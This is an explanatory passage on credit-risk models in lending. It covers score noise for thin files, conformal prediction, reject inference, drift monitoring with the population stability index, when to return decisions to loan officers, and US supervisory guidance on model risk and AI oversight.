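An applicant can pass all these checks and still have a less reliable score than other people. Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied this in *How Costly is Noise?* using US credit records for 50 million people. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen person who did not default. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUC of a widely used score was 0.72 among mortgage applicants with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 among those with 10 to 14.

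The AUC was also 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. To find out whether a better model would help, Blattner and Nelson trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on 364,979 applicants. Fitting separate models for each group or giving the groups equal weight in training had virtually no effect on the gaps. Differences in the files, such as few accounts or a past default, explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people who had never defaulted, whose first default seems harder to predict. The records lacked the information needed to predict default as accurately for these groups, so changing the algorithm would not close the gap.

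In Blattner and Nelson's model, a lender combines an applicant's score with the average risk in the applicant's group, and gives a noisier score less weight. Suppose two applicants, one with a thick file and one with a thin file, both have scores that imply a PD of 3%, and their group averages 8%. The lender gives the thick file's score four times the weight of the group average, and the thin file's score the same weight as the average. Combined on the log-odds scale, the adjusted PDs are 3.7% for the thick file and 4.9% for the thin one. At the hotel loan's break-even PD of 4.76%, a bank that decided automatically would approve the first applicant and decline the second. This adjustment makes sense only if the score does not already account for the thickness of the file.

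### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a popular way of expressing a model's uncertainty, replaces the single estimate with a set of possible outcomes. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe the usual procedure, which leaves the existing model unchanged. For a lender it works as follows:

1. Take past loans with known outcomes that played no part in building the model. Say there are 999, of which 30 defaulted.
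2. Score each loan by one minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. With a PD of 3%, a repaid loan scores 0.03 and a defaulted loan scores 0.97.
3. Choose an error rate, say 10%, and sort the scores. The threshold is the score in position 0.9 × (999 + 1), the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.08.
4. For a new applicant, compute the score that each outcome would have, and keep the outcomes that score 0.08 or less.

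The hotel has a PD of 3%, so "repays" scores 0.03 and stays, while "defaults" scores 0.97 and drops out.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time, on average over loans like those in the sample, even if the model is poor. But a set includes "defaults" only when the PD is at least 92%. If no borrower has a PD that high, the sets miss every default and still reach 90%, because they are right about enough of the good payers.

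In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) found that prediction sets can leave out a rare outcome when it occurs. They tested 15 datasets, including one of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients and one of 1,000 German borrowers. In the worst result, the prediction sets included the rare outcome in under 1% of the cases where it occurred. Using a separate threshold for each outcome raised this share by an average of 61.7 percentage points. That average also covers medical and industrial data, and the two credit datasets have default rates of 22% and 30%, far above those of most loan books.

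In the example, the threshold for repaid loans would be the 873rd smallest of their 969 scores, say 0.07. For defaulted loans it would be the 28th smallest of 30, say 0.98. The set would then contain only "repays" for a PD below 2%, only "defaults" for a PD above 7%, and both for anything in between. Singh and colleagues refer a case to a person unless the set contains exactly one outcome, so the hotel would go to an officer.

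At least 90% of future defaulters will now have "defaults" in their set. Most applicants with that label will still repay, because 96 repaid loans had a PD above 7%, more than three times the total number of defaults. A lender that declined them all would be ignoring the relative costs of rejecting a borrower who would repay and approving one who would default. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, consider it unclear how valuable these sets are to human decision makers, since coverage has no simple relation to their goals. An officer who sees "repays or defaults" learns less than one who sees a PD of 3%.

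Singh and colleagues also treat an empty set as a sign of unusual inputs. It is a poor sign with these scores because the set depends only on the PD. Under the single threshold, every applicant with a PD between 8% and 92% gets an empty set, even if its inputs are ordinary. The applicant at +1.5 and −1.5 gets the same set as any other company with the same PD, so a bank that uses this method still needs the joint check on the inputs.

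The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the probabilities would be the same whatever order the new loan and the past ones came in. Drift breaks this assumption. No recent test on credit data shows how far coverage might fall, but tests in other fields have found large drops. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five kidney disease models with a 90% target, which covered between 80% and 98% of cases in the original data but under 25% in a second group of patients. *Distributional conformal prediction* (2019) reports that a standard 90% interval for daily stock returns can cover only about 50% of them when volatility is high. Lee's *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that coverage on eight supply chain tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic fell by very different amounts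 under the same change.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, reduce the loss by giving recent cases more weight. This gives lenders limited help, because the outcomes needed for a one-year PD are known only for loans that are at least a year old. Zhou and colleagues, some of whom work at the US bank Capital One, use a small recent sample to train a second model that estimates where the old one is likely to be wrong. With only two outcomes, default or no default, this amounts to re-estimating the PD from newer loans, which also can't be done until their outcomes are known.

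### Applicants like those the bank used to decline

Reject inference fills in outcomes for declined applicants to try to extend the model's valid range to people the bank has never lent to. Whether the model needs it depends on why the bank declined them. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) explains that if acceptance depended only on recorded characteristics, logistic regression needs no correction. The model must still have the right functional form, since it may be extrapolating to scores at which the bank approved nobody. The problem is worse when officers relied on facts missing from the data, as with the young companies' order books. The study's example is an applicant with a good score whom a lender turns down because of a County Court Judgment, an English court order to pay a debt.

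Besides reweighting the accepted applicants, lenders can use self-learning, which labels some declined applicants with the model's own predictions, retrains the model and repeats the process. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) reports that an adjusted version outperformed earlier methods on a real credit dataset, and proposes a way to compare methods without inventing labels for the test. Self-learning still relies on a model of accepted applicants to label declined ones, so it can repeat that model's mistakes.

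A lender can also buy credit bureau data on how declined applicants handled other debts, although *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that some lenders cannot afford or obtain them. Blattner and Nelson used such records to study declined mortgage applicants. They counted an applicant as defaulting if a credit card, car loan or home-equity line was at least 90 days overdue within two years of the application. Among approved applicants, this measure was closely related to mortgage default. But declined applicants never had to make the mortgage payments, and those payments alone might have caused a default.

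A bank cannot fully check any of these methods without making new loans. Two methods may fit the accepted loans equally well, even if one puts the default rate of declined applicants at 8% and the other at 16%. If the bank lent €2,000 each to 200 randomly chosen applicants from this group, it would expect 16 defaults at the lower rate and 32 at the higher, a difference large enough to tell the rates apart in most trials. With an LGD of 40%, the defaults would cost €12,800 or €25,600. Even then, the bank would have tested only small loans in one year's economy.

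### Does the officer know any more than the model?

Sending an out-of-range case to an officer may not help. If the bank has lent to very few shipping companies, for example, its officers have probably seen very few too. The benefit of a referral therefore depends on why the case is out of range.

Some cases only look strange. The officer can phone the hotel and learn that an agency employs its staff, or that the turnover figure has an extra digit. Once the data is corrected, the model may be usable. Other cases are new to the model but familiar to a particular officer, such as one who spent ten years at a shipping bank. The software should send these cases to that officer rather than to whoever is free.

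When the case is new to everybody, the objection is largely right. Experience with hotels may even make an officer overconfident about ships. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, found that practitioners relied on their own experience and expertise especially when models did not perform as claimed. It also found exasperation over whether the uncertainty could be fully addressed. Singh and colleagues derive the price at which a review is worth buying by assuming that the reviewer is always right. They also consider a reviewer who errs at a fixed rate, but an officer's error rate may be highest on such new cases. Manual review also has drawbacks for applicants. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that it takes longer and exposes them to differences between loan officers.

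An officer who has no more information than the model can still ask for more, such as signed contracts or a valuation of the ship. She can also lend less, or take collateral that limits the loss whatever the probability of default. If she can do none of this, referring the case to her adds only delay and a signature, so the bank should have a standard answer ready, usually to decline.

A bank that always declined cases outside the model's range would never learn about them. Blattner and Nelson describe the same problem for borrowers, since people who cannot get credit now will have thin files later. To extend the range, the bank can set aside a fixed amount for small loans outside it and record every outcome. A separate 90% conformal threshold for defaults requires at least nine defaults, or about 300 loans at a 3% default rate. If each loan is €20,000 and the LGD is 40%, the expected loss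 is €72,000. If the true default rate is 9%, the expected loss is €216,000, and the officer who approves the programme has to accept that risk without a reliable PD.

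## When should drift return authority to officers?

Drift is a change, after a bank deploys a model, in who applies, in the data, or in how often borrowers with given characteristics default. It affects many applicants at once, whereas the checks on a validity range test one at a time. The bank can respond by recalibrating the model, lending less, or returning decisions to officers (reversion) when a preset condition is met. Reversion takes scarce staff time, so a bank should reserve it for problems that officers can solve.

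### Applicants, defaults and data feeds

Suppose the hotel's bank starts working with a broker who sends it many restaurants. The mix of applicants changes, but restaurants with a PD of 3% may still default 3% of the time. If they do, the PDs need no correction, even if applicants are riskier than before. The PDs become unreliable only if the restaurants fall outside the model's validity range, or if this broker's clients are riskier than their accounts suggest.

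In the second kind of drift, the applicants look the same as before but default more often. For example, if energy prices double, hotels whose accounts imply a PD of 3% might default at a rate of 6%, and last year's accounts would not show the change.

A faulty data feed can change a borrower's score when the borrower's chance of repaying hasn't changed. If a supplier starts reporting turnover in thousands of euros, the model may treat a hotel with sales of €2 million as one with sales of €2,000. An error this large is easy to catch, but software that fills blank fields with the average without warning can produce plausible PDs for months. Sending the cases to officers helps only if they read the original accounts, because the figures on their screens come from the same feed.

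In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) use "data drift" for a change in the underlying data and "concept drift" for a change in its statistical properties. They report that the Covid crisis caused both. A bank facing both can't assume that fixing one has fixed the other.

### The population stability index

Supervisors require banks to check whether current applicants still resemble those in the development data, and the usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts applicants into score bands and compares each band's current share with its original share:

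PSI = sum over all bands of (current share − original share) × ln(current share / original share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose four bands each held 25% of applicants when the bank built the model:

| Score band | Original share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Highest scores | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
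| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.133 |

By convention, a bank takes no action when the PSI is below 0.10, investigates when it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and builds a new model when it is above 0.25. This bank's PSI is in the middle range.

The PSI does not depend on the direction of the change. If the default rates of the four bands are 6%, 3%, 2% and 1%, the expected default rate has fallen from 3% to 2.4%, because a larger share of applicants is now in the safer bands. If the shares were reversed, with 40% of applicants in the riskiest band, the expected default rate would have risen to 3.7%, but the PSI would still be 0.133. If the default rate doubled in every band while the mix of applicants stayed the same, the PSI would be zero.

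The population stability index (PSI) is undefined when a band is empty, because it uses the logarithm of each band's share. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that leaves empty bands out, which can hide drift. If four bands started at 25% each and became 1%, 25%, 25% and 49%, the PSI would be 0.93. If the last few applicants also left the lowest band, making the shares 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, the PSI would drop to 0.17 even though the drift had grown. A bank can avoid this by giving every band a small minimum share.

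Banks also compute the same index for individual inputs, which helps them find the cause of drift. If the index is near zero for every input except turnover, the bank should check the turnover feed before rebuilding the model.

### Where the marks of 0.10 and 0.25 come from

Potgieter and colleagues trace both marks to a 1994 work by Lewis, who coined the index's name and suggested the marks in an example. He noted that a value above 0.25 could reflect a change in the lender's own policies, not only in the people applying. Later textbooks repeated the marks as rules of thumb. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that lenders use them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

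Both error rates depend on the number of applicants. If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of applicants roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bands. With four bands, the product exceeds 11.3 only 1% of the time, so the bank should be surprised by a PSI above about 0.28 with 40 applicants, 0.028 with 400 and 0.0028 with 4,000. A PSI of 0.133 or higher would arise by chance about 15% of the time with 40 applicants and less than once in a billion times with 400.

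Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million sets of applicants for each of several cases. With 50 applicants in ten bands and no change in the population, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of the sets. A bank that rebuilt its model whenever the PSI reached 0.25 would therefore often replace a sound one in a small corporate portfolio. They also tested a real shift, equivalent to a PSI of 0.1. With 500 applicants, the index almost never reached 0.25, which they count as a failure to detect drift. That seems a little harsh, because an accurate measurement of a true value of 0.1 should stay below 0.25. The simulation cannot show whether a shift of that size is bad enough to justify a new model.

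Their replacement divides each squared difference in shares by the original share and adds up the results, which gives 0.14 for the four bands above. Its critical values depend on the number of applicants, the number of bands, and how large a shift the bank will tolerate. The choice of test can change the result. In one example with 500 clients in ten bands, the PSI was 0.060, which is green under the usual cutoffs. The new statistic gave red, and a third standard test gave green.

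In the version of the new method that its developers prefer, the sample size determines the tolerated shift. It is about half a percentage point per band for 500 clients in ten bands, and 0.06 points for 10,000 clients in 20 bands. A large bank would therefore get red alerts for changes that hardly affect its losses. The developers also describe a version in which the bank sets the tolerance directly, which seems better suited to deciding who should approve loans. The bank in the example could set it at the shift that would raise the expected default rate from 3% to 3.5%.

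### What to watch before the defaults arrive

A population stability index (PSI) can't show whether borrowers with a given score have become riskier. The bank has to wait for repayment data to find out. If the link between accounts and default changes in March, a loan granted that month can miss its first payment in April at the earliest. If default means being 90 days overdue, the loan cannot default before July, and the bank can't compare the March loans with their predicted one-year probability of default until the following March. By then it will have made another year of loans with the same model.

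Banks therefore need earlier signals. The timings below assume monthly payments.

| Signal | Available after | What it can detect | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank or unusual inputs | Hours | A faulty feed | Errors that look like ordinary values |
| PSI for scores and inputs | Days or weeks | A change in applicants | Small samples; the bank's own marketing |
| Missed first payments | One to two months | Fraud; very weak borrowers | Payment errors |
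| Loans 30 days late, compared with older loans at the same age | Three to four months | A change in the link | Payment holidays; government support |
| Defaults within a year | Twelve months or more | PDs that are too high or too low | A bad year for the whole economy |

Suppose in past years 100 of every 2,000 loans were at least 30 days late after four months, and 60 of the 2,000 defaulted within the year. This year 150 of 2,000 are late at that point. If the same proportion of late loans to defaults holds, the bank can see eight months before the full-year results that it should expect 90 defaults, a PD of 4.5% instead of the model's 3%.

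The US company Upstart, whose AI models assess borrowers for partner banks and credit unions, does something similar in more detail. Its models estimate how likely a loan is to move between stages of lateness in each month of its life, so the company need not wait for defaults, which come three to five months after the first missed payment. It uses these data to calculate an index of how far the economy has pushed defaults above or below a long-run average. A value of 1.25 means defaults are 25% above that average.

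Early figures are less reliable than later ones. At the end of April 2026, Upstart's index was 1.36 for February and 1.42 for March. Upstart (2026) later revised these to 1.35 and 1.37, so two thirds of the apparent rise disappeared. The proportion of late borrowers who default can also change. When a bank lets hotels postpone their payments for six months, the number of late loans falls even though the hotels' finances have worsened.

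### Eighty defaults instead of sixty

Once a year's outcomes are in, the bank can test calibration, meaning whether the predicted and actual default rates agree. For 2,000 loans with a PD of 3% the model implies 60 defaults. Suppose there are 80. If the loans default independently, the standard deviation is

√(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) = 7.6,

so 80 is 2.6 standard deviations above 60. A correct model would produce 80 or more defaults less than 1% of the time, and the bank would conclude that the PD is too low.

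But borrowers share an economy, so their defaults are not independent. Suppose the true default rate averages 3% over many years but varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The standard deviation of the number of defaults is then 21.4, nearly three times as large as under independence, and 80 is only 0.9 standard deviations above the average. A count this high would occur quite often even if the long-run PD were accurate.

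The test cannot show whether defaults rose because of a flaw in the model or a weak economy. Comparing groups of borrowers helps somewhat. If defaults rose by about a third in every grade and at other lenders too, the economy is the more likely cause. If they rose only among companies that came through the new broker, the model probably lacks some information about those companies. Neither pattern is proof, since a recession can raise defaults among hotels but not pharmacies.

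For the next loan, though, the cause may not matter much. If borrowers are going to default at 4% this year, a PD of 3% overstates the profit on lending to them, whether or not 3% is the right long-run average. A borrower with a true PD of 4% is still worth approving on the hotel loan's terms, because the break-even PD is 4.76%. The bank loses money on borrowers nearer the cut-off. If every PD is a quarter too low, a model PD of 4% means a true PD of 5.3%, and the bank should move its cut-off from 4.76% to 3.57%.

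A senior manager can make that correction with one decision, without involving officers. It works because the model still ranks borrowers correctly and only the level of risk it predicts is wrong. When the ranking has failed, moving the cut-off won't repair it, and someone has to check individual cases for information the model lacks.

### What happened to lenders' models during Covid

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Bholat and colleagues report that about 35% of them saw their machine learning models perform worse. The likely reason was large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment and postponed mortgage payments, after which banks had to recalibrate traditional models as well.

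The survey covered models for all purposes, including fraud detection and customer service, so the 35% is not specific to credit models. It recorded the decline in model performance only as "small" or "large", and had no question about whether banks had handed decisions back to staff. Half of the banks said that machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none said less important.

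Upstart's loans from 2021 show one lender's drift more closely. Early in the pandemic, government payments and lower spending left many Americans with more money, and defaults on the company's platform fell by about half. When the support ended in late 2021, default rates returned to their old level or higher. In Upstart's *Q2 '22 Earnings Call* (2022), its chief financial officer said most loans from 2021 would miss their return targets, after 12 quarters of loans that had beaten theirs by a wide margin.

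Investors had some warning. In March 2022, more than four months before the August call, S&P Global (2022) reported that a Wedbush Securities analyst had downgraded Upstart's shares because bundles of its 2021 loans seemed to be deteriorating faster than those from the previous three years.

Upstart's chief executive at the time, Girouard (2022), defended the model in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model*. He said it was better than ever at telling safe borrowers from risky ones, and he distinguished this ability from the overall level of defaults, which changes with the economy. He claimed that the model separated risks five times as precisely as the standard FICO credit score across almost two million loans. He also argued that no model can reliably predict major economic events or changes in policy.

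The distinction is sound, and it fits a model that ranks borrowers correctly but gets the overall level of risk wrong. However, the evidence comes from the company itself, and the returns were partly forecasts. Investors who bought the 2021 loans paid a price that depended on that level, so a good ranking did little to help them. The banks that kept the lower-risk loans were better off. Girouard reports that all their quarterly batches up to the end of 2021 were on course to meet or beat their targets. These banks had little reason to suspend the model for their own borrowers.

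Nobody in these accounts handed the applications to officers. Some banks and investors paused or reduced their lending through the platform, which Girouard attributes to fear of future losses. Upstart worked on the calibration and later described a significant upgrade to the model's ability to react to the economy. Upstart (2026) reports that its economic index has been above 1.0 since February 2022 and peaked at 1.68 in January 2024. The index stood at 1.53 on 3 November 2026.

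Three years after the first problem, Upstart made the opposite mistake. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that the model detected signs of stress in the summer of 2025 and tightened its standards. The share of loan requests that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in a quarter, and then the signals returned to normal. The company's technology chief blamed the model's design and random variation in its samples, as well as real volatility. Girouard preferred a model that overreacts to one that underreacts, "because it did revert". Investors sued, and according to Banking Dive they allege that executives knowingly made the model more conservative.

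### A reversion ladder

Few lenders publicly describe what they do when a model drifts. According to Potgieter and colleagues, banks commonly rate monitoring results red, amber or green, and may rebuild a model after a large shift. The Bank of England's survey and Upstart's statements document recalibration and reduced lending. None of these practices is a rule for when officers take over decisions and when they hand them back to the model.

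The following ladder is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrations that a bank would have to replace with its own.

| Step | Trigger | Who can invoke it | Fallback | Evidence needed to restore the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | PSI above the bank's tolerance, or late payments 25% above those on older loans at the same age | The model's owner | The model decides as before, with weekly reports | The cause, in writing, and two normal months |
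| Wider referral band | Late payments 25% higher for two months in a row | The model's owner, who informs the senior manager the same day | Officers decide more cases around a corrected cut-off | Recalibrated PDs that match late payments on the newest loans |
| Suspension for one segment | The model no longer ranks borrowers in the segment, or an event such as the forced closure of hotels | The senior manager for credit risk or a named deputy | Officers decide the segment, with lower approval limits | Results from new loans in the segment, checked by someone who did not build the model |
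| Full suspension | A corrupt feed, or failed ranking in most segments | The senior manager; for a corrupt feed, any member of the monitoring team for up to one day | An older model or strict policy rules; officers take the largest loans | For a feed, corrected inputs and a rerun of affected cases; otherwise independent tests and a period of parallel running |

A bank need not take the escalation steps in order. A corrupt data feed justifies full suspension within the hour, because every probability of default is suspect and the repair may take only a day. A gradual rise in late payments leaves time for the earlier steps.

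If the model understates PD, the referral band should move down as well as widen. With the better officer from the earlier example, cases were worth referring if their PD was between 1.4% and 7.9%. If the model's PDs are a quarter too low, those limits correspond to model PDs of 1.0% and 5.9%. A bank that only added a point at each end would refer applicants with a model PD of 8% to officers. Their true PD is almost 11%, so the bank should decline them automatically.

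Frequent tests also produce false alarms. A monthly test with a 1% false-alarm rate gives at least one false alarm in about 11% of years. Running it on ten segments raises that to about 70% if the results are independent. Waiting two months before widening the band reduces the risk of reacting to a false alarm, but allows another month of bad loans if the alarm is real. Upstart's experience in 2025 shows the harm in reacting to short-lived signals.

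The requirements in the last column are the hardest to meet. Suppose the bank wants to confirm that the default rate is back to 3% and not still 4%, with a 5% chance of rejecting a good model and a 10% chance of restoring a bad one. Even if defaults are independent, it needs the outcomes of about 2,800 loans, which take a year to arrive. No bank will keep its model switched off for that long, so the bank has to rely on borrowers' first payments, restore the model in stages, beginning with small loans, and state in advance which results would make it switch the model off again.

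During a suspension, the bank can keep running the model without acting on its output. This shows which loans the model would have approved, but because of selective labels, the bank sees outcomes only for the loans officers made. If officers decline all hotels, there will be no hotel loans to test the model against, and it could stay suspended for hotels indefinitely. A few small test loans would prevent this, as they would for cases outside the validity range.

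### One thousand applications and 120 decisions

Most steps of the ladder fall back on officers, so how much of it a bank can use depends on how many officers it has. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and its officers can decide 120. If it suspends the model completely, 880 applications go undecided on the first day. After four working weeks the backlog is 17,600, which would take the officers 147 working days to clear if no new applications arrived.

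The smaller steps also use up this capacity quickly. If the officers already handle 80 referrals a day, they have room for 40 more. The lender can either widen the referral band by that amount or suspend the model for a segment with 40 applications a day, but not both. Ten officers who decide 12 cases each in an eight-hour day have 40 minutes per case. Deciding all 1,000 cases would leave them less than five minutes for each.

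A large automated lender could hardly fall back on officers. Upstart's platform made about 321,000 loans in the second quarter of 2022, or around 3,500 a day, and the company now says more than 90% of its loans involve no human intervention by Upstart.

A calculation shows when full suspension is worth it. Suppose all 1,000 applications are for loans on the hotel's terms and all have a model PD of 3%, but the true PD may be higher. The officers approve 50% of future defaulters and decline 10% of good payers, as before, and each review costs €150. An undecided application earns nothing. The expected daily profits, in thousands of euros, are:

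| True PD | Model approves all 1,000 | Officers decide 120, the rest wait | Officers decide 120, model approves 880 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,480 | 257 | 1,559 |
| 4% | 640 | 205 | 768 |
| 5% | −200 | 152 | −24 |
| 6% | −1,040 | 100 | −815 |

If the true PD is 4%, the model understates the risk by a quarter, but suspending it would still cost the bank more than €400,000 a day compared with doing nothing. Full suspension becomes the best of the three options only when the true PD passes the break-even point of 4.76%. Even then, much of the benefit comes from the loans the bank stops making. At 6%, ending automatic approvals saves €1.04 million a day, and the officers' decisions add €100,000. A bank short of officers can get most of that protection by changing the cut-off.

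The table assumes that demand stays at 1,000, but it may jump in a shock. UK businesses made more than 1.6 million applications for Bounce Back Loans, a pandemic scheme, by October 2020. The government accepted the risk of the whole scheme in advance by guaranteeing the loans in full. Lenders did not assess creditworthiness, so neither a model nor an officer had to judge whether the borrower would repay. Bholat and colleagues note that some banks used machine learning to process the many applications for guaranteed loans.

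### Would officers do better in a shock?

The case for officers is that they can find out what has happened since a borrower's last accounts. When travel stops, an officer can phone a hotel and learn that a hospital has rented every room for its staff, information that a model built on past accounts lacks.

The objection to returning authority to an officer is that her experience is as old as the model's data. An officer who has spent ten years lending to hotels in good times has never seen one close for three months. She may react by declining nearly everyone, which looks prudent and avoids blame but takes no skill. Calling one hotel also won't tell her how many hotels will fail. That depends on the economy, which she has no obvious advantage in predicting over a model that uses this month's late payments. Researchers have studied lending decisions in Italian banks during the Covid shock.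 Neither the Bank of England's survey nor Upstart's figures compare officers with a model.

Officers probably help most when a shock has different effects on borrowers who look alike in the data, such as hotels with and without a hospital contract, and least when it raises everyone's risk by a similar amount. Upstart's account of its 2021 loans describes the second situation. Officers reading the files one by one would have been slow to discover that all the PDs were too low.

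The value of referring a case also depends heavily on what the officer sees. Suppose the drifting model gives the hotel a PD of 2.9% when the true figure is 5%. Referring the case to an officer who judges independently, with the error rates used above, is worth €1,270. The officer described earlier who mostly follows the PD approves 95% of future defaulters and declines 2% of good payers when the PD is below 3%. Referring the case to her is worth −€226, slightly worse than the −€200 from automatic approval, because she repeats the model's mistake and the bank pays €150 for the review. When a bank returns decisions to officers because it no longer trusts the PD, it should hide that PD from them or replace it with a corrected one.

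## What do bank supervisors expect of model use and human approval?

None of the main supervisory texts on bank models requires an officer to approve every loan. Supervisors focus on how a bank builds, limits and monitors its models, and they mostly let the bank choose which cases a person sees. The texts differ more in legal force. European Union law requires banks that calculate capital from their own ratings to add human judgement to their models, while the current US guidance creates no obligations.

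### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), was the main US text for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the OCC, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which is shorter and gives fewer instructions.

In both texts, the agencies ask for "effective challenge". This means critical review of a model by people who are objective, know enough to find its faults and have enough influence to get them corrected. These people review the model and not the loan. On most other subjects the two texts differ:

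| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Any quantitative method, even one that relies on expert judgement, if the output is a number | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic, fixed rules, generative AI or agentic AI |
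| Validation | Before first use where feasible; a review at least once a year | Generally before first use, with room for urgent needs; no set interval |
| Overrides | Record them, examine the reasons and track the results | No mention |
| Known weaknesses | Senior management should respond, for instance by restricting the model's use | Users should understand them; limits on use are one option if the bank starts before validation ends |
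| Results outside the bank's thresholds | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" | The same steps "may be warranted" |

Neither text has a rule for handing decisions back to officers. The agencies came closest in 2011, when they advised that banks could rely on "other models or approaches" when a model had known limitations. That could mean using an officer's judgement, but it could also mean using an older scorecard.

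Of the passages that were lost, the one on overrides matters most for human approval. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), its version of SR 11-7, treats overrides as evidence about the model. If users often ignore or reverse the output, or if their changes consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

That reasoning applies to an override based on the cancelled contract, but not to one based on the hotel limit. A bank that treated overrides based on the limit as evidence of a fault in the model might rebuild a model that works. To avoid this, it has to separate overrides by reason, as the OCC recommended in its rescinded 1997 guidance. SR 26-2 contains no replacement for that advice or for the passage in SR 11-7, although a bank can still track overrides in its ordinary monitoring.

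In SR 11-7 the agencies also warned that users are less likely to challenge a model's result when it works to their advantage. A lender with a sales target, for example, will probably query a PD of 6% that blocks a loan before a PD of 3% that seems too low. The agencies also warned that users may start to discount the output of an overly cautious model. If a bank doubles every PD for safety, its officers may learn to halve them. SR 26-2 keeps the advice to listen to users but omits both warnings.

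Although SR 11-7 was guidance rather than law, the agencies wrote much of it as a list of things banks should do. In SR 26-2 they promise that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote says they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank merely for failing to analyse its overrides, but she could still object if the bank kept lending heavily on a model it knew to be broken.

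The new definition of a model may cover only part of an automated lending decision. The hotel bank's PD model falls under SR 26-2. But a rule that lets software lend up to €100,000 to any company with a PD below 1.5% is arguably a fixed rule, and the agencies exclude fixed rules unless statistical, economic or financial theory underpins them. A bank that applied SR 26-2 narrowly could therefore validate the PD estimate carefully and never ask anyone to challenge the cut-off, even though it accepts the risk by applying that cut-off.

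The agencies left banks to choose suitable controls for generative and agentic AI under their own risk management. At the same time, the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

### The OCC's framework for its examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC returned to the excluded systems in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), and in a framework that helps its examiners review how banks use AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers ordinary systems. Earlier in the year, the OCC had already supported a "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI that kept human oversight in banks' workflows, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

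The framework covers credit decisions, among other activities, but the OCC considers it more relevant to generative and agentic AI than to the models under SR 26-2. The hotel bank's PD model therefore stays mainly under SR 26-2, while a language model that reads the hotel's accounts and drafts a recommendation falls under the framework.

Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. An examiner who follows this principle would look at software that approves loans by a fixed rule, even if SR 26-2 excludes the rule itself.

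The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and adds that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

The following account of human review, risk tiers, monitoring and fallback relies on law firms' summaries. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the two definitions that the human controls are based on. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output or action before anyone uses it or the system carries it out. With a human on the loop, a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The bank can choose between them according to the consequences of an error, the system's autonomy, the volume of cases and whether it can reverse an action.

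In lending, the choice depends heavily on whether a decision can be reversed, because a bank cannot simply take back a loan it has paid out. Suppose software approves 110 loans an hour on the hotel's terms, and a corrupt data feed lets through companies with a true PD of 6%. The bank expects to lose €1,040 on each loan. If the person on the loop takes an hour to notice and stop the software, the expected loss is €114,400. An officer in the loop might have caught the error on the first loan, but each case takes 40 minutes, so the bank would need more than 70 officers to keep up.

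Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces the OCC's four risk tiers. The lending examples are:

| Tier | Typical features | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly with full or partial autonomy; high impact; hard or impossible to reverse | Real-time credit decisions |
| 2, high | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision; human on the loop; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting |
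| 3, moderate | Supports a decision, with a human in the loop; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summaries of documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action; no customer or financial data; full human control | General questions from staff |

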